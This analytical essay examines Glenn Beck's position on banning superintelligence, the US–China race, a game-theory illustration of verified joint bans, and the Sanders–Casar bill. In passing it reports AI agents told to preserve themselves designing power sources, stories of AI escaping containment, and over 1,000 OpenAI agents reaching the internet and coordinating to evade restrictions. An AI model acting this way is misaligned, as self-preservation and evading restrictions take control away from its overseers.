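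This is a clever reply because it rests on national self-interest, as the China objection does. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off with the weapon whatever the other side does, so promises to stop tend to collapse. If Tegmark is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, neither side gains anything by building one, and Americans need to believe only that China's leaders want to stay in power, not that they are acting in good faith.

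But China's leaders would also have to accept that they could not control superintelligence. Tegmark based this on the gene-editing case and the party's general fondness for control, and quoted no Chinese official. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who also signed the Statement, came closer to giving evidence in remarks that Mowshowitz reproduces. According to Harris, Xi Jinping personally asked that his last meeting with President Biden include an agreement to keep AI out of both countries' nuclear command and control systems.

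### What Beck made of the answer

Beck restated Tegmark's point, saying China would know that it was going to lose control. "They're control freaks," he said. "And we'll lose control of our own country." He asked Tegmark to confirm that the superintelligence "will be running everything," and Tegmark said "Exactly" three times.

Blaze Media's staff went further than either man did in the transcript, writing that control was the only thing China values more than technological dominance.

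Beck already believed that nobody could control a superintelligence. He had said so to Kokotajlo six months earlier, and the phrase "control freaks" is also his. The rest of the reply came from Tegmark: the suicide race, the Cold War parallel and the conclusion that Beijing would therefore hold back. Beck endorsed these arguments without adding to them or testing them. He didn't ask what would happen if Chinese leaders thought they could control a superintelligence, or how Americans would find out about a secret project. In May he had asked JD Vance whether America was winning, but neither Beck nor Tegmark brought that up here.

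Beck accepted Tegmark's answer about the Chinese Communist Party, but he was still unsure whether Americans could be stopped. He asked whether anyone could catch Altman, or others with laboratories and computing time, before they pursued superintelligence. "Is that even possible?" he said.

Tegmark said yes, because governments already do this with every other industry. Drug companies once sold what they liked, until thalidomide caused terrible birth defects and the public demanded safety standards. He said it had harmed over 100,000 American babies, but that is badly wrong. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his case better, since a regulator that could block a drug before it was sold protected people. He added that even a sandwich shop has to pass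 a health inspection before it opens, and that exempting AI companies would be "corporate welfare".

Beck answered "Right" to much of what his guest said, though he may only have been keeping the conversation moving. He then urged his audience to sign a call for a prohibition, which a government would have to impose, even though he had opposed regulating AI in 2013 and again in 2023. He told them that losing control of technology would be "the end of humanity", and that "it has to stop".

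Beck said people need not be afraid of AI as long as they treated it as a tool and stayed in charge of it, but he thought they would become slaves if it turned into "general intelligence or super intelligence". The Statement he signed covers only superintelligence, so the ban does not address his fear of general intelligence.

Altman has continued to worry Beck. In the summer of 2026, Altman said that people were now "in the singularity" and that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Beck did not share his excitement, according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026).

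In the Stuckey interview, Beck passed on a much harsher version of the idea that governments would refuse superintelligence, which he attributed to an unnamed source high up in the technology world. The source expected governments to step in as superintelligence came closer and say, "Stop, not allowed." If people like Altman refused, powerful states that feared losing control, especially Russia and China, might "start offing people" who wanted to build it. Tegmark had argued that Beijing would restrain its own scientists, while Beck's source was talking about killing people who would not stop. Stuckey asked whether that was really the only way, but Blaze Media left Beck's answer for the video.

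## Can America beat China and also stop superintelligence?

Beck's two aims are consistent if America can beat China in the AI race while both countries stay out of a race to superintelligence. Tegmark's "suicide race" argument relies on this distinction. Whether the two races can be kept separate in practice depends on how much they overlap, what Beijing wants, and who in America would enforce a ban.

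### Two races on the same machines

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy, had drawn the same distinction four months before Tegmark, in more hawkish terms. In June 2025 he told the House committee on competition with China that America was in two races. The first was for commercial, military and geopolitical advantage. Beall wanted to win it by keeping American technology away from Chinese military researchers, cutting the bureaucracy that delays AI for soldiers and spies, and supplying allies before Beijing does. The second was to superintelligence, and he thought nobody could win it. He proposed narrow talks with Beijing on superintelligence and perhaps a treaty, provided each side could verify what the other was doing.

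The best defense of Beck's consistency is that someone can want American companies to beat Chinese ones at chips, drones and medical software, and also want neither country to build a machine that takes power from both. Ronald Reagan expanded the American military and then, in 1987, signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles, and few people thought the treaty made him soft on Moscow.

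Beall was less absolute than Tegmark, though. He described the danger as superintelligence in the wrong hands or without guardrails. That leaves open that it might be safe in the right hands and with good guardrails, and anyone who believes that has a reason to keep racing.

The main difficulty is that both races use the same chips, the same electricity and largely the same models. A data center that trains a system to design drugs could also train one to design better AI. Beck has touched on this overlap. In an undated commentary, apparently from 2025, on The Glenn Beck Program's page on a radio station's website, he warns that AI may soon build its own power grid, and describes tests in which an AI agent told to preserve itself began designing ways to generate electricity. Immediately afterward, under the heading "Progress without recklessness", he says that Trump wants America, not China,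 to lead in artificial general intelligence. Beck had spent April 2025 asking for more power plants so that America could win.

Arms control has dealt before with materials that have both civilian and military uses. Power reactors and bombs both use uranium, but most reactors need it enriched to about 3 to 5 percent and bombs to around 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. AI has no agreed threshold of this kind. Governments could cap the computing used to train a model, but methods improve, so a cap that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

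The worst overlap is in AI that does AI research. Any company would want it, because it makes every other product better and cheaper. It is also how recursive self-improvement would happen. Eric Schmidt's million AI programmers would win the race against China, but they would also start the race to superintelligence. A ban on superintelligence would probably have to restrict such systems well before they became superintelligent, so America would have to give up some speed in the race that Beck wants it to win. That could be worth doing, but Beck hasn't told his listeners about the tradeoff.

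### Stopping together and stopping alone

The following example shows when a country would want to stop. The numbers are the author's illustration, not estimates. Two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. A country scores +10 if it builds one that it controls, −10 if its rival does, −100 if whoever builds it loses control, and 0 if both countries stop. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives one country's average score for different chances that the builder keeps control.

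| Who builds (author's illustration) | 95% chance of control | 80% chance of control |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country | 0 | 0 |
| This country alone | +4.5 | −12 |
| The rival alone | −14.5 | −28 |
| Both countries | −5 | −20 |

The 4.5, for instance, is 95 percent of 10, minus 5 percent of 100. In that column, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. So both countries build and end up at −5, although each would have preferred the 0 they would get if both stopped. A promise to stop would not hold here without heavy penalties for breaking it.

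At 80 percent, building alone scores −12, so a country that knew its rival had stopped would want to stop too. Above about 91 percent, it would want to build. But if the rival builds, a country that has stopped gets −28, compared with −20 if it races. With these numbers, stopping is the better bet only for a country that thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to stop. Inspections are valuable because they can make each country more confident that the other will stop.

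The "suicide race" argument therefore supports a joint, verified ban much better than a unilateral one. If nobody could ever control a superintelligence, as Tegmark and Beck believe, a country would have no reason to build one, but a country that stopped alone would still suffer the −100 when its rival went ahead.

However, a rival that no longer felt hurried might be more careful. If its chance of keeping control rose from 80 to 90 percent once it had no competitor, stopping alone would score −19, slightly better than racing. That is a reason to slow down first, but only if the rival uses the extra time for safety.

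The example also assumes that both countries agree on the odds. If Washington thinks the chance of control is 80 percent and Beijing thinks it is 95 percent, Washington would keep an agreement and Beijing would be tempted to cheat.

### Would Beijing join?

Tegmark's answer to Beck assumed that Beijing would stop its own companies from building superintelligence. But a month earlier, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had said publicly that AGI was only a beginning and the ultimate goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Beijing has shown it can discipline Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies. Regulators stopped the stock-market listing of its affiliate Ant Group in 2020 and fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion the next year.

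So the government could probably have made Alibaba drop the goal but apparently hasn't. Officials may regard Wu's words as marketing, and some of those words surely are. Or they may think the party could control whatever Alibaba built, which would undermine Tegmark's argument.

Other evidence suggests that China has some willingness to cooperate. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for cooperation on AI, and Xi Jinping had earlier reached an agreement with President Biden on AI and nuclear weapons. Alvin Graylin, who used to run the electronics company HTC's business in China, argues that nobody can win an AI arms race and that the two countries would gain more by cooperating. But his case is mostly about what would be good for both countries, and governments often turn down things that would be good for them. The nuclear agreement included no inspections, and neither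 side gave up any technology. China might well join a ban, but nobody has yet made it an actual offer.

The size of the American lead limits how long America could safely pause alone. A six-month pause would use up a three-month lead but not a one-year lead. In May 2025, Vance estimated the lead at a year or two, and China has since narrowed the gap on at least one measure. Such comparisons cover only released models. A race to superintelligence would depend on what companies are running in private, and outsiders know little about that in either country.

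### Would Washington?

Washington has ruled out a joint ban more clearly than Beijing has. On 22 September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres opened the speeches at the United Nations General Assembly by calling for "responsible pacing of AI" and more safeguards. He was drawing on a new UN scientific report that warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Less than an hour later, Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

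Trump also announced that AI was now officially called superintelligence, and he promised that America would win it, Revell reports in *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (2026). This may have been only branding, but it erases the distinction between AI and superintelligence that Beck's position depends on. If all AI is superintelligence, then beating China at AI means building superintelligence, and anyone who wants to ban superintelligence wants America to lose.

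Trump questioned the credibility of the people predicting that AI would kill everyone, saying they were the same ones who had said global warming would do so within 12 years. Some of them may be, but Beck and Steve Bannon, who both signed the Superintelligence Statement, are not climate campaigners. Wrong predictions about the climate also would not show that anybody can control a superintelligence. The UN report contains a stronger argument for Trump's side. If the risk is slight, the situation may be closer to the 95 percent column than the 80 percent one, and a country that trusts its own engineers will then want to go first.

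Trump also claims that criticism of AI and data centers helps China, Weiss (2026) reports in *Trump*, an article for the conservative site RedState. Beck's company, Blaze Media, employs people on both sides of that dispute. In *Steve Deace* (2026), the BlazeTV host Steve Deace wants a pause in building data centers and asks who really benefits from them. His colleague Sara Gonzales argues in *The ‘AI will kill us all’ crowd is fighting the wrong war* (2026) that the real AI race is about military strength, not a robot rebellion.

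Gonzales has a point, since China would not need superintelligence to use AI in a war over Taiwan, and a ban on superintelligence would not prevent that. But her argument treats the Chinese military threat and a loss of control over AI as alternatives, when a country can face both at once. Developing AI faster to counter China may also make a loss of control more likely.

Another conservative alternative is to keep developing AI under better rules. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column on a conservative opinion site, favors regulation and security over a ban. That approach would suit people who expect the dangers to arrive gradually, with time to fix each one, better than it suits Beck, who has said the last step to superintelligence could happen overnight.

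### What Beck has said since signing

Beck has grown more alarmed since October 2025, but the remedies he has recommended are milder than a ban. On 2 June 2026, Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) covered his response to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had told Joe Rogan that AGI was already here in the latest chatbots. The headline presents this claim as Beck's warning, but the article attributes it to Andreessen and says that Beck considered it critical information. On 23 July, according to the summary of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), he discussed "terrifying stories" of AI systems escaping containment, which raised doubts about whether people can control AGI.

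In early August, after Sam Altman said that humanity was in the singularity, Beck explained the term by comparing it to a black hole, where a ship past a certain point cannot reverse its engines and must fall in (Blaze Media, 4 August). "We are there," he said. "So now what do we do?"

Beck's first answer was to "make sure that China doesn't control" the outcome. He did not want AI to be "evil immediately because it's a surveillance tool for China". His second answer was that towns should bargain hard with companies that want to build data centers. He said a town could refuse outright, or refuse unless the company got rid of everyone's property tax or paid for 20 percent of everyone's electricity.

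Neither step is a prohibition. Beck's black hole image also conflicts with his request ten months earlier that his audience sign a call for one, because a ban is pointless if nobody can reverse the engines. He said something similar in 2013, when he told viewers that nothing could stop the Singularity. But he may have meant only that the world cannot go back to a time before powerful AI, in which case it could still refuse to take the next step.

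The remark about China fits the two-races view better than it first seems. People control surveillance tools, so Beck was talking about the first race. But he was answering a question about the singularity, which belongs to the second race, where he thinks nobody would be in control.

The advice to towns conflicts with Beck's earlier call for more power plants. If many towns followed it and said no, construction would slow down, which by Trump's reasoning helps China. Beck would presumably answer that Americans should not have to pay for the race through their electricity bills. That is a fair answer, but it means winning is no longer his only concern.

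By October he was describing the problem in religious terms. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI* (2026), he links AI to the Tower of Babel and the Book of Enoch, and warns that it will give people abilities "we have not earned". This worry applies equally to American and Chinese AI, and to systems far short of superintelligence.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Statement that Beck signed did not specify who would impose a prohibition. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent and democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed an answer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

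As Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarize it, the bill would do much more than the Statement asks:

- It would ban superintelligence permanently, while the Statement would allow it after scientific consensus and public consent.
- It would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place.
- The agency would monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
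- Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.
- American foreign policy would aim to stop superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, work with allies, and export controls.

The definition is also far broader, covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most people would call that AGI. If Andreessen is right about current chatbots, the bill might ban products that millions of people already use. A separate clause covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is much closer to what frightens Beck.

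*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites a recent incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that AI was less regulated than the average food truck, nearly the same comparison Tegmark had made to Beck using a sandwich shop.

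The bill is weakest on China. The ban and the pause would bind American companies at once, while the agreements with other countries would come later, if at all. Until then, America would be in the position that scores −28 in the example above. Export controls would help by slowing China, and a short pause would do little harm if the American lead were long enough. But the pause has no fixed length and could be long. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much less ambitious agency, opened a year after Congress created it and then had to write its rules.

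Conservatives at Beck's company objected mainly to the new agency. Chapados (2026) wrote in *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?* that the bill might please critics of AI but could turn out to be "bloated leftism". Beck's co-author Justin Haskins (2026) was more concerned about the dangers, writing in *Bern notice* that they "deserve to be taken seriously". But he objected to putting Washington in charge, and added that overseeing frontier AI would be harder than running a railroad or a postal network.

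The comparison is only partly fair. Running a railroad well means providing a service every day, whereas a ban requires the government to detect and stop one kind of project. Washington has done that reasonably well with private nuclear weapons. But the government would need inspectors who understand what is happening inside the largest data centers, and it would be competing for them with companies that pay far more. Haskins is right that this would be difficult, but it would be difficult under any ban, including the one Beck signed.

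Beck does not appear to have taken a public position on the bill. Haskins's column does not establish Beck's position, even though the two men often agree.

### Who could enforce a ban that Beck would accept?

Beck's reaction to an earlier Sanders proposal suggests how hard this would be. In June 2026 Sanders called for the government to take a 50% stake in each of the biggest AI companies, with voting shares and board seats, and hold the stakes in a public fund. Beck agreed with part of the complaint, saying developers had built their systems "on your back". But he begged listeners not to let the government "get deeper in bed with these AI companies", according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026). He believed the companies were learning to manipulate people and the government would use this power for its own "evil schemes". He cited the COVID-19 pandemic as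 an example of such partnerships.

This does not commit Beck to opposing a ban, because owning a company is different from regulating it. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money by shutting down the company's best model, so someone who wants a ban has good reason not to let the regulator share in the profits. Still, a regulator that can enter any data center and order a model destroyed would be very powerful, and Beck has spent years warning about much weaker agencies.

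He doesn't trust the companies to police themselves either. Blaze Media reported that he told Tegmark that Altman "believes he's creating God". Beck would find a global authority even less acceptable, since he has written books against the Davos elite.

The measures that seem to suit Beck best need no new agency, but they are weak. A town can turn down a data center, but the company can then build in another town or country. Goble's Substack post, *AI is racing toward a point where humans lose control*, says Beck proposes a constitutional amendment to deny AI legal personhood forever. That would stop a court from giving a machine rights that made it harder to shut down, but it would not stop anyone from building the machine. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describes another bill from the same day as Sanders's, a bipartisan one that would have a federal standards institute write voluntary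 guidelines for using AI agents safely.

A treaty between Washington and Beijing, like the one Beall suggested, may come closest to what Beck could support. The 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's sites without a world government, and Beck already thinks of the problem in Cold War terms. A treaty with China would need an American office with the power to inspect American laboratories, since China would not accept one-way inspections. Congress could limit that office to the few companies with enough computing power to attempt superintelligence, and forbid it from owning shares in them or regulating what their chatbots say.
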